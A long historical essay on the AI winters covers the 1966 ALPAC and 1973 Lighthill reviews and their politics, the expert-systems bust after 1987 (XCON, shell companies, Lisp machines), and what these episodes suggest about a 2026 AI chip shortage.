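# What past AI winters show about how slowdowns reset expectations and research culture

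## What the AI winters were and how a chip shortage would differ

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply after high hopes. The phrase echoes "nuclear winter" and became known through a warning that the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott gave on a conference panel in 1984. The panel was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The usual account has two winters, one after critical official reviews in the 1960s and 1970s and the other after the market for business software sold as AI began to collapse in 1987.

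The AI industry has a different problem in 2026, because customers want more chips than factories can make. A bad enough shortage could slow AI down while people still want to buy it. The winters are the natural precedent for how a slowdown affects forecasts and research habits, but how much we can learn from them about a shortage depends on what caused them.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and expert systems

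In symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1960s to the 1980s, the programmer writes facts and rules in a logical notation, and the computer searches for a chain of steps that leads to a goal. By 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw had a working program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems of mathematical logic this way. Such programs kept the search short with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually help but sometimes fail.

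The number of plans a program has to search grows very quickly with the number of steps. If every step offers ten possible moves, there are a thousand possible three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. In the *Lighthill Report*, a 1973 collection by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill named this "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. One way to avoid the problem was to limit a program to a small simulated world. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 thesis program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered typed questions in good English about coloured blocks on a simulated table. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column on the history of AI in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that the famous demonstration dialogue followed a careful script and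 that the program never worked reliably, even within its world of blocks.

A neural network instead gets its behaviour from data. It consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection until the outputs fit a set of examples. The best-known early machine, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

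In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out a hard limit on networks with a single layer of weights, called perceptrons. A unit with two inputs, for example, fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold. It cannot compute XOR, which requires it to fire only when exactly one input is on. The unit must stay silent when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together exceed it too, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a short comparison of past and present booms, cites XOR in explaining why most researchers gave up on perceptrons.

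Extra layers between input and output remove the limit, but they require a way to set the additional weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to one, back-propagation, which traces the error in the output back through the layers and corrects each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. The method needed large amounts of data and of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and they also need large amounts of both.

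Expert systems, which belong to the symbolic side, are programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" questioned the specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced it back through the rules and asked the specialist what to change. Mycin, from Stanford, diagnosed blood infections. XCON turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers into specifications that the factory could build, and its first release had 480 rules. Many developers ran such programs on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. According to Senator, buyers came to dislike expert systems because the programs gave unreliable answers near the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain.

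### Who paid for AI research before 1990

A few sponsors, most of them military, paid for most early AI research in the United States. The Air Force paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist, and the Navy funded the laboratory where Rosenblatt developed his perceptrons. One civilian exception was the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field.

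The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing. ARPA (renamed DARPA in the early 1970s) provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Most of the money went at first to MIT and Stanford, and later to Carnegie Mellon as well. The terms were loose. For example, Project MAC, an MIT project on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. In Britain, the main funder was the Science Research Council, which supported AI through its computer science grants.

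Companies joined in during the 1980s. Senator gives a typical estimate of about $1 billion for commercial investment in 1985 alone, and firms such as IBM, General Motors and Texas Instruments built systems for their own use. By the National Research Council's figures, federal funding for AI research rose from about $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and DARPA's budget lines for basic and applied work still made up roughly 70 per cent of the total in each of those years.

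Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* gives several reasons why the field depended so heavily on the mood of government agencies. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, and they needed large, expensive computers. For decades they produced little that a company could sell, so other sponsors had little reason to come in, and researchers had to keep persuading the existing ones that a spectacular success was close. A change of mind in one office could therefore affect most of the leading laboratories at once. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in the same magazine, describes the AI of the last century as mostly academic and government-funded, and that of this century as mostly commercial and investor-funded. It adds that both needed the fastest computers of their day.

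### A short chronology

- 1966: ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the work of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, advised the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation that useful machine translation was nowhere in sight. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, dates from it the end of substantial American funding for the subject for some twenty years.
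- 1973: Lighthill's survey for the Science Research Council came out, with sharp criticism of basic research on robots and language. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI, and the loss lasted for almost a decade.
- From about 1980: Companies took up expert systems and start-ups multiplied. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project, and in 1983 DARPA answered with the Strategic Computing programme, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years.
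- From 1987: Sales slumped, investors turned away from AI start-ups, and cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship effort to build a self-driving land vehicle.
- The 2010s: Neural networks brought the money back. In 2012 AlexNet, a network that Hinton and two students ran on graphics chips, easily beat all its rivals in an image-recognition contest, and investment went on to outstrip the boom of the 1980s.

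Historians dispute whether the 1970s were an AI winter. Senator keeps to the two-winter account, while *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* cites the research community's continued growth during that period.

### Capability-driven slowdowns and supply-driven pauses

In a capability-driven slowdown, sponsors and buyers withdraw because the technology, though readily available, falls short of what its makers led them to expect. One example, from between the second AI winter and the present boom, is IBM's attempt to build a healthcare business on Watson, the program that had beaten human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM lost billions on the attempt, according to Communications of the ACM.

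In a supply-driven pause, buyers still want the product, but producers cannot get an input such as chips. Computer memory, which goes into every phone and laptop, is an everyday example of such a shortage in late 2026. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to last through mid-2027, with prices still climbing, and says supply is unlikely to balance demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

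The chips that train and run AI are also in short supply. Most of the pressure falls on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes processors to other firms' designs. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June 2026 that customers were asking for more than the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later, Nvidia and other designers of AI chips still could not get enough capacity on TSMC's most advanced production lines or in its advanced packaging plants, which mount processor and memory chips together in one unit (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

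The chip shortage has not yet caused a pause. TSMC is speeding up its expansion, and other manufacturers are taking some of the orders it cannot fill. The shortage would cause a pause only if it became so severe that developers could no longer get the additional compute they need to train better systems or serve more customers.

An AI winter and a chip shortage would give people different information. A sponsor who cancels a project because the program failed has learned something about the program and can spend the money on other things, while a customer waiting for chips has learned about factories and may hold the money until the chips arrive. We need evidence to tell whether this difference affects what people forecast and how researchers work.

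Real episodes can also mix causes. In 1969 the US Congress restricted military money for basic research because of concern during the Vietnam War about the military's influence over universities, not because of any failure in AI. During the 1980s boom, researchers were in short supply. At the 1984 panel, Roger Schank, another Yale researcher, recalled an ARPA representative complaining that the agency had more money for research than there were researchers to spend it on. A supply-driven pause could also turn into a capability-driven slowdown if developers had promised their investors improvements and then lacked the chips to deliver them.

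### What to track, and what each kind of evidence can show

Slowdowns can change expectations, institutions and research practice, and the three need not move together.

An expectation reset is a lasting change in what researchers, sponsors and the public forecast that AI will do, and by when. A year of gloomy headlines is not enough to count as one, because the forecasts may recover with the next product.

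The institutions are the field's funding agencies, laboratories, companies, learned societies, conferences and university courses. Some react much faster than others. After the 1980s boom, money for start-ups dried up quickly, but Communications of the ACM found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the subject in large numbers.

Research practice means what researchers do, from the problems they choose to the results they accept as proof. It is the observable part of research culture, which is the shared habits of a field, including how its work gets funded and published. What researchers call their work is separate from research practice. In the worst case McDermott described in 1984, everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects, which a laboratory can do without changing any experiments.

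It takes several kinds of record to cover all of this. Funding bodies' archives, which include letters and minutes, can show who decided on a cut and why. Published histories are weaker on this; the National Research Council says its chapter on AI relies largely on published accounts and interviews, and hardly at all on the records of the people and agencies involved. Company and programme records show when money and staff were lost, and sometimes which technical failure led to the loss.

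Membership numbers, conference attendance and how often terms appear in print measure the size of a slump, though counting uses of "artificial intelligence" will miss people who continued their work under another name. Identifying a reset in expectations requires dated forecasts from before and after the slump. Press coverage helps show the public mood. Surveys of published papers can reveal changes in methods or standards of proof that funding tables would not show. Interviews can help explain people's motives, but later events may affect how they remember the past.

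Market data, especially prices, help distinguish a shortage from a loss of demand. Natural experiments are outside events that change one condition for some people or firms but not others, so the two groups can be compared. They come from computing and from other industries and sciences, and they are most relevant to what happens to research when an input runs short.

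## Funding cuts by official review, 1966 to 1975: the archival record

Some of the cuts in AI funding between 1966 and 1975 followed disappointing results, and others had political causes. The British cut, which historians know best, followed disappointing results and also had political causes.

### American cuts: translation, the Vietnam War and speech

The first large cut came in machine translation. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, concluded that computer translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. The committee also found no shortage of human translators, so the government had no pressing need for a substitute. It did recommend support for computational linguistics (the scientific study of language by computer) and for tools to help human translators.

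The translation cut is the clearest case of sponsors withdrawing because a technology disappointed them. They already had a good alternative, against which the committee measured the new technology. But the sponsors had also funded ideas that lasted beyond the translation projects. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had come across these problems in the 1950s, defended that work in the 1973 collection by Lighthill and colleagues. He granted that machine translation had failed as a technology, but pointed out that its researchers had worked on exact algorithms for language, handling grammar and meaning together, and heuristics for searching large stores of word meanings. In his view, AI researchers later received credit for ideas that had started in machine translation.

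The restriction Congress placed on military money during the Vietnam War was a political cut. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates it to 1973, but the original provision, the Mansfield Amendment, was part of the military authorisation act of November 1969. It stopped the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but Haigh describes a lasting change at ARPA, which wanted a more direct military justification for its grants and attached more conditions to them.

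The law came more than three years before Lighthill's report, so the report cannot have caused it. This complicates the usual story, in which British criticism of AI spread to American sponsors. Haigh also questions whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory set off an international collapse in funding.

ARPA's speech programme is harder to classify. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research. Its written target was to produce systems that could understand connected sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with errors below 10 per cent. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976, although it accepted only sentences that fitted a restricted grammar. The agency did not fund a second programme. An archived copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dates the agency's frustration with Carnegie Mellon's speech work to between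 1971 and 1975, and lists general cutbacks to academic AI research in 1973 and 1974.

An encyclopedia's list is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Officials may have wanted a usable product rather than the result they had specified, or the new rules may have left them less freedom to fund open-ended research. Choosing between these explanations would require the agency's own correspondence, and correspondence of this kind does exist for Britain.

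### Lighthill's three categories

James Lighthill was a specialist in fluid mechanics with no background in AI. The Science Research Council asked him for an outsider's view because applications for AI grants were increasing. He sorted the subject into three categories, labelled A, B and C.

Category A was advanced automation, or machines that would replace people at particular tasks such as reading print, recognising speech or assembling products. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system. Its researchers built models of the brain, or of mental processes such as memory, and compared them with data from biology and psychology. Category B was the "bridge" between the two, and Lighthill described its main activity as building robots. He used "robot" for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so a program that played chess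 or moved imaginary blocks counted as one.

Lighthill's case against B started from how little A and C had in common. Each had a clear purpose and a neighbouring field that could judge its results, engineering for A and the life sciences for C. AI was therefore a single subject only if work in B connected them, and Lighthill thought B deserved money mainly for what it could contribute to the other two. He credited its researchers with some very useful programming languages. Otherwise, he found that programs did well when people had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow problem, and that general-purpose programs always disappointed.

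Lighthill was also hard on A, because he compared it with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same years. His example was an automatic landing system from the British firm Smith's, which used conventional control methods and landed aircraft better than people did. The licensing authority required evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Still, work in A and C had some respectable achievements. He expected both to prosper over the next twenty-five years by moving closer to the fields that used them, while B lost prestige and then money, until AI split apart.

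The published survey recommended no specific cuts and contained no budget. Lighthill noted that this version left out everything he had written about particular British research. It therefore includes his reasons for thinking poorly of category B, but not what he told the council about Edinburgh, the largest British centre.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave one general technical reason why the broad programs failed, the combinatorial explosion. It affects stores of knowledge as well as searches for a plan. Suppose a program has to consider every group of facts that might bear on a question. Each added fact doubles the number of groups, so ten facts form about a thousand groups, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only ten more facts in the same time. This is what Lighthill meant when he wrote that the explosion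 rapidly cancelled the benefit of more computer power.

Heuristics keep such a search short, but Lighthill did not count them as a success for machine intelligence. He took "heuristics" to mean knowledge that people had gained from experience and stored in the program. For example, after twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player. They chose moves with a human-written formula that scored each position, while the computer contributed speed and reliability in looking a few moves ahead.

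Some researchers told Lighthill that SHRDLU, a program that conversed about coloured blocks, had restored their optimism. In a postscript, he expressed great admiration for the work but pointed out that a large computer could only just hold a slow conversation about a very small world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider world.

### The replies

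The council printed four replies with the survey. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, gave the most thorough defence of B and said the letter should stand for basic research. Its purpose, in his view, was to find out which mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were economical or resembled anything in a brain. He thought that A and C would run short of new ideas and trained people if the council stopped supporting B.

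Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, used an analogy from Lighthill's own field. Aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight, and wind tunnels are equipment for testing it, not the bridge itself. Robots, in Michie's view, were equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that was still at a primitive stage.

Stanford's John McCarthy also objected, in his 1974 *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, that the three categories left out the field's main scientific work. He argued that how a problem can be solved depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead without studying brains or building a product.

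Both McCarthy and Sutherland rejected the idea that AI researchers had overlooked the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy said that the field had recognised it from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He also thought that Lighthill had missed the hard research problem of how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. These are good answers to the charge of ignorance, but they do not show that anyone had a way around the explosion. McCarthy conceded that some colleagues had been briefly over-optimistic, and Sutherland held that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would go.

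Part of the disagreement was about how long a science may go without practical results. Lighthill, Michie and McCarthy debated at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973, and the BBC televised the event. In a note in the online archive SAILDART (1990), McCarthy recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. He recalled Lighthill replying that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy regretted that the BBC had cut the exchange, because it might have shown viewers how readily Lighthill would give up on a science. The story fits Lighthill's other views, but it is one opponent's memory after many years, and the note misdates the debate to 1974.

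Two of the four printed replies largely supported Lighthill. Needham thought "artificial intelligence" was a pernicious label for a very mixed set of activities. He wrote that a council would penalise good work if it refused to support anything under that name, and would waste money if it gave the name privileged access to funding. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, agreed that the main justification for AI was the light it could shed on human thought. His one complaint was that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He proposed the name "cognitive science" for the study of thought and perception, from logic and linguistics to psychology and the physiology of the brain.

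The defenders also made large concessions. Sutherland judged much of British work in category B to be about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and said that spending a sum such as £1 million on it immediately would not pay. McCarthy complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody makes a computer do something new and publishes a paper to announce it, often without a coherent explanation of how the program works. This was a criticism of research culture, specifically of what the field accepted as a research result, which Lighthill's survey hardly discussed.

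Michie and Sutherland also agreed that British groups needed the PDP-10, an American computer. The leading US laboratories wrote their software for it, and groups without one could not run the programs they wanted to build on. The argument over AI's results was therefore partly about access to computing power.

### How the council commissioned the report

*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library to reconstruct how the Lighthill report was made. The record starts with a letter to Lighthill from Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, dated 20 September 1971. Agar concludes that the council gave Lighthill early guidance on the direction of a report that was supposed to be independent.

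Jon Bushell, a Royal Society archivist who has written about Longuet-Higgins's papers, calls it quite a strong steer about what the report would find. The council had an obvious financial interest, because Edinburgh and Sussex were both asking for money to buy expensive computers from the United States. Bushell thinks the council was worried about the cost.

Some complaints about Lighthill's method can also be checked against the files. By a later estimate, he worked on the report for thirty-nine full days at £12.60 a day, for a total of £491.40. Michie objected that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but never asked for their opinions. Agar's account of the people Lighthill planned to contact supports this, since everyone Agar names from the list worked in Britain. In May 1973, after publication, Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten other American researchers wrote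 to Flowers themselves.

Agar thinks Lighthill's report reflected his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, and not simply what the council wanted. An earlier paper of Lighthill's, on noise from moving air, is good evidence of this belief. It founded a new branch of acoustics, but long before the AI report he held it back for sixteen months to rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines. With these views, he might well have condemned category B without prompting.

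Haigh, who cites Agar's article, goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. On Agar's account, the council had doubts and chose a reviewer who was likely to share them. If Haigh is right, the council had already made its decision and used the report as a pretext, so the report is weak evidence of how disappointing AI really was.

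Agar's evidence supports the view that the council steered the survey, but it does not establish that the council had already decided to close a laboratory. The council printed two hostile replies alongside the survey, one of them by Michie. In 1972 its own panel on long-range computing research had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. The council also continued to give grants to Edinburgh staff, including Michie. Haigh may still be right about what some officials wanted, since they may not have put it in their letters, but Agar's reading requires fewer assumptions.

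Whichever reading is correct, disappointing results and politics both played a part. Lighthill doubted what general-purpose programs could do, and several people in the field shared his doubts. The decisions to review AI in 1971 and to give the job to an applied mathematician with strong views about useful research were political, made by a council with a limited budget.

### Edinburgh after the report

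The Edinburgh department had serious problems before Lighthill wrote his report. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had handled much of its routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970. According to Bushell, the remaining members then quarrelled over who should take on that work and who could use the computers, and the university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group a department of its own. James Fleck, in a 1982 study that Agar quotes, wrote that AI's publicity and its concentration on research rather than teaching also annoyed departments elsewhere in the university that had heavy teaching duties.

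In 1974 the university placed most of its AI work in a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and gave Michie a small separate unit. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex the same year. Bushell suspects that Longuet-Higgins's support for Lighthill hastened the move, since it cannot have helped his relations with Michie.

In a letter of November 1982, Lighthill claimed that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with the main work going well while Michie moved to the sidelines. He said that the university's head, John Burnett, and a former head, Michael Swann, agreed. But Lighthill was defending his own report, and Swann was among the people he had thanked in it, so the letter is better evidence of what Lighthill had hoped to achieve than of how well the research went.

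Michie saw the same events as damaging, and in *Lighthill 17 years on* he described a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who used AI to study the mind and those who used it to build systems that apply expert knowledge. Lighthill had predicted that the field would split, and in a 1986 interview he said that AI had developed very much as he had forecast. If Michie is right, though, the report helped cause the split by changing the main sponsor's decisions, so the outcome is not a fair test of Lighthill's foresight.

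### From the 1982 review to the Alvey programme

The recovery in Britain also began with an official review. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported on AI research to the council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council. Agar records that they recommended better staffing and facilities for Edinburgh. Alonso (2024), in *The Early Days of the AISB*, a short history of Britain's AI society, summarises them as arguing that Lighthill had been right in 1973 but would have been wrong in 1982.

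Both reviewers were among the people whose help Lighthill had acknowledged in 1972, and Needham had backed him in print. They had some reason to support the new policy without disowning the old one, and claiming that the facts had changed let them do so. The claim may also have been true, because companies began to adopt expert systems in the early 1980s. We cannot tell from the review alone whether officials had changed their minds about the technology or had found a respectable way to compete with Japan.

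Meanwhile, a meeting the council held in September 1982 had renamed the work "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The council accepted the meeting's findings, which became the AI part of the Alvey programme, the British government's joint research effort with industry in the 1980s. Alonso remarks drily that a new brand was all the field had needed. Alvey also became a reference point for later policy. Georghiou (2018) recounts in *To every thing there is a season* that a House of Lords committee went back to the programme's official evaluation in 2018 to learn how Britain had managed AI in the past.

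### How deep the British cut went

Historians disagree about how much money British AI lost between 1973 and 1982. Bushell writes that funding for basic research dried up quickly. Alonso calls the British winter "rather mild" and cites the council's actions. It set up a standing panel on AI in 1974, promoted a computer network linking Edinburgh with Manchester and two national laboratories in 1976, and created a group to advise on AI software in 1977. Edinburgh and Sussex started their first AI courses in the 1974–75 academic year.

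Alonso once helped to run the AI society and worked from its papers, so the history gives more weight to the people who stayed in the field. Its evidence is mostly about committees and courses, which cost far less than laboratories. The council could have done everything on the list while reducing its research grants. Bushell gives no figures. Yearly totals of the council's spending on AI would settle the question, but neither author provides them.

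The surviving letters are much better evidence of motives. They show who approached Lighthill, whom he consulted, and how he later justified the result. They also correct the popular story in which an independent scientist examined AI, found that it had failed, and so caused a winter. But a sponsor's files cover only the people who applied to that sponsor, not the whole field. Gregory, for example, had set up his new Bristol laboratory with Medical Research Council money, so his work there would not appear in the Science Research Council's accounts.

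## The expert-systems bust from 1987: company and programme records

The expert systems of the 1980s largely avoided the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had blamed for AI's disappointments, because their builders replaced most of the searching with rules for one narrow job. But the rules needed constant maintenance by expensive staff, which few customers could afford.

### How XCON configured a computer

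DEC sold its VAX computers as sets of parts. A typical order had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, with many restrictions on how they could fit together. Customers often left out something the machine needed. Technical editors at DEC checked the orders by hand, which held up production.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who gave the 1984 warning) built a program to do this job. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program, which DEC came to call XCON, worked. The program had a database describing each of the 420 parts that DEC supported for the machine, a working memory for the order and the unfinished design, and 772 rules, each with a list of conditions and a list of actions. The usual figure of 480 rules for the first release counts only those about configuration. The rest were general rules that the program needed to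 carry out the task.

The program repeatedly looked for a rule whose conditions all matched the working memory, then carried out that rule's actions. This changed the memory, so other rules could apply. One rule, for example, covered a disk drive that needed two controllers. If the program was assigning devices, still had such a drive to assign, and had two suitable controllers with nothing attached, it assigned the drive to both. An average order took about a thousand of these steps and two and a half minutes of computer time.

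Each rule could lead, on average, to three others, so trying every path through hundreds of steps would have been impractical. The program hardly searched, because the conditions on each rule were strict enough to prevent choices it would later have to undo. It sometimes had to try several arrangements only when ordering the modules on one type of data channel.

McDermott began work on the program in December 1978 with two manuals and five or six days of lessons on the VAX. After about four months, it had fewer than 200 configuration rules and could handle only the simplest orders. Over the next four months, he changed or split rules as specialists pointed out mistakes, and the program's knowledge of the subject almost tripled.

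In October and November 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found twelve errors in its knowledge. Once the rules were corrected, the program configured all the orders correctly. This was a good test of whether the program could do the job, but only for one model of computer and the parts DEC sold in 1979.

### What it cost to keep the rules current

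By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules. DEC kept bringing out new parts and computers, so its staff changed roughly half of the rules every year, or about a dozen every working day. Changing one rule could affect others because they all used the same working memory. DEC developed a new rule language to make the system easier to maintain.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Communications of the ACM, 1989), in which members of DEC's team looked back on ten years of work.

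The system was probably still worth the money to DEC. The company claimed that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a lower estimate of $25 million and reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Neither source shows the calculation behind its savings figure. But even if each of the 59 staff cost DEC $150,000 a year, the total would be about $9 million, well below either estimate.

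Few other companies had so many similar orders. A firm that used an expert system a few hundred times a year also needed people to update the rules, but it had much less to save. According to Communications of the ACM, companies bought software to automate expertise and then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. A shortage of AI specialists had also driven up wages. Scarce labour therefore contributed to the bust, although the programs needed so much labour because of their design.

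Brittleness made this work hard to avoid. XCON had no general understanding of computers, so if DEC introduced a part that the rules did not cover, the program could not work out where the part belonged. In other fields, a program could do its task well and still save little. Senator's example is medical diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job.

Many expert systems never reached routine maintenance. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described a program that turned astronomers' observing proposals into detailed instructions for planning and scheduling. They called it one of a very few rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation. They had some reason to stress how unusual their system was, but other evidence also suggests that working examples were scarce. Almost every textbook and magazine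 discussion of expert systems used XCON as an example.

### The companies that sold shells

A shell is the part of an expert system that applies rules. The customer supplies the rules, which contain the specialist's knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford made an early shell, Emycin, by removing the medical knowledge from the diagnosis program Mycin. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group sold shells and consulting.

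Senator attributes their failure to the shells' lack of built-in knowledge. Most of the cost of an expert system came from collecting a specialist's knowledge and turning it into rules, and a customer who bought a shell still had to do all of that. Buyers wanted programs that already contained the knowledge for their line of business.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's main AI programme of the 1980s, describes two of these companies in detail. IntelliCorp began in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, which sold biologists access to a program for planning gene-cloning experiments. Sales were poor, and in 1983 it brought out a general shell called KEE. The following year DARPA gave the company $1,286,781 to develop a far more ambitious version, which would plan, consider several hypothetical situations and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these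 abilities, but nobody had tried to combine them all in one program. A second DARPA order brought IntelliCorp another $2.8 million between 1985 and 1989.

Feigenbaum and nineteen other computer scientists, most of them connected with Stanford, each put in a few thousand dollars to found Teknowledge. Its expert-system shell for the IBM personal computer cost $12,000. DARPA budgeted about $1.8 million for Teknowledge to build ABE, a shell meant to work for any subject, and in 1986 the agency's programme manager asked for $5.4 million more. DARPA also funded a second company with similar goals, hoping to improve its chances of getting at least one such shell.

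Neither company succeeded. Teknowledge delivered ABE late, and it did not sell. General Motors, a major investor in the company, insisted on programs in the widely used language C, but Teknowledge had written ABE in Lisp, and its second DARPA contract did not cover a translation. Teknowledge eventually paid for one from other funds. It closed its research division when the contract ended, and merged with another firm, American Cimflex, in 1989. At IntelliCorp, the lead researcher, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987. The remaining staff each worked on their own part of the shell, and the parts never fitted together.

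Both companies survived by going back to consulting and custom programs, although most of the other start-ups of the early 1980s disappeared. Carnegie Group and Inference lasted until larger firms bought them in the late 1990s. The stock market delisted Teknowledge's successor in 1993 because so few people were trading its shares. The best-known shell companies thus spent years after the bust as smaller and more ordinary businesses.

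### The makers of Lisp machines

Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated (LMI), sold Lisp machines. Texas Instruments and Xerox had their own versions. The machines came with excellent programming tools. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes trying out a Symbolics system decades later. It rates the tools as still better in many ways than current ones, but the AI programs of the period as much less impressive.

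Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers than the makers of specialised machines had, and Senator argues that those makers could not keep up with rivals on that scale. Developers also moved from Lisp to languages such as C and C++, which removed the main reason to buy a Lisp machine. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA had bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was moving away from them, and soon had to provide other hardware.

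A customer could stop buying Lisp machines and still run expert systems on a cheaper computer, so falling sales of the machines exaggerate the loss of demand for AI software. Measuring the two declines separately would take yearly sales and staffing figures for both Lisp machine makers and AI software companies. Neither Senator nor Roland and Shiman give any revenue or layoff figures for Symbolics or LMI. The evidence on which companies failed and why is good, but it isn't enough to work out how many jobs or how much revenue the industry lost.

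### Why relational databases lasted

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies started to sell at about the same time. A relational database stores information in tables and lets users find records by their contents without knowing how the computer has arranged them.

Expert systems and relational databases had similar beginnings. Both started with bold ideas that some people thought impractical, and researchers in universities and companies then built impressive prototypes. Researchers in both fields won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing, and both technologies reached customers through start-ups with close university ties. IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, did the crucial work on relational databases. Oracle, the best-known company to sell them, became one of the world's most successful businesses, and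 the databases became standard for storing corporate data.

Haigh attributes the difference to most companies' struggle to build the expertise they needed to use expert systems well. Databases were also easier to fill and update. Databases and expert-system shells both start empty, but a company already has orders, payrolls and stock lists to put into a database, and clerks add more as they work. The rules for an expert system are mostly in specialists' heads, and a knowledge engineer has to get them out. When a product changes, a clerk can usually update a database by adding a row to a table, while XCON's staff might have had to rewrite several rules.

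Hype alone can hardly explain the bust. Relational databases also went from university research to start-ups, and they kept their customers because they were useful at a cost ordinary companies could afford.

### The Fifth Generation project and Cyc

Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, aimed to build computers that could reason and communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, and many members of Congress believed them. In the United States, the project mattered most as an argument for spending more. Roland and Shiman judge that the project contributed significantly to Japan's computing infrastructure, but that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the following decade.

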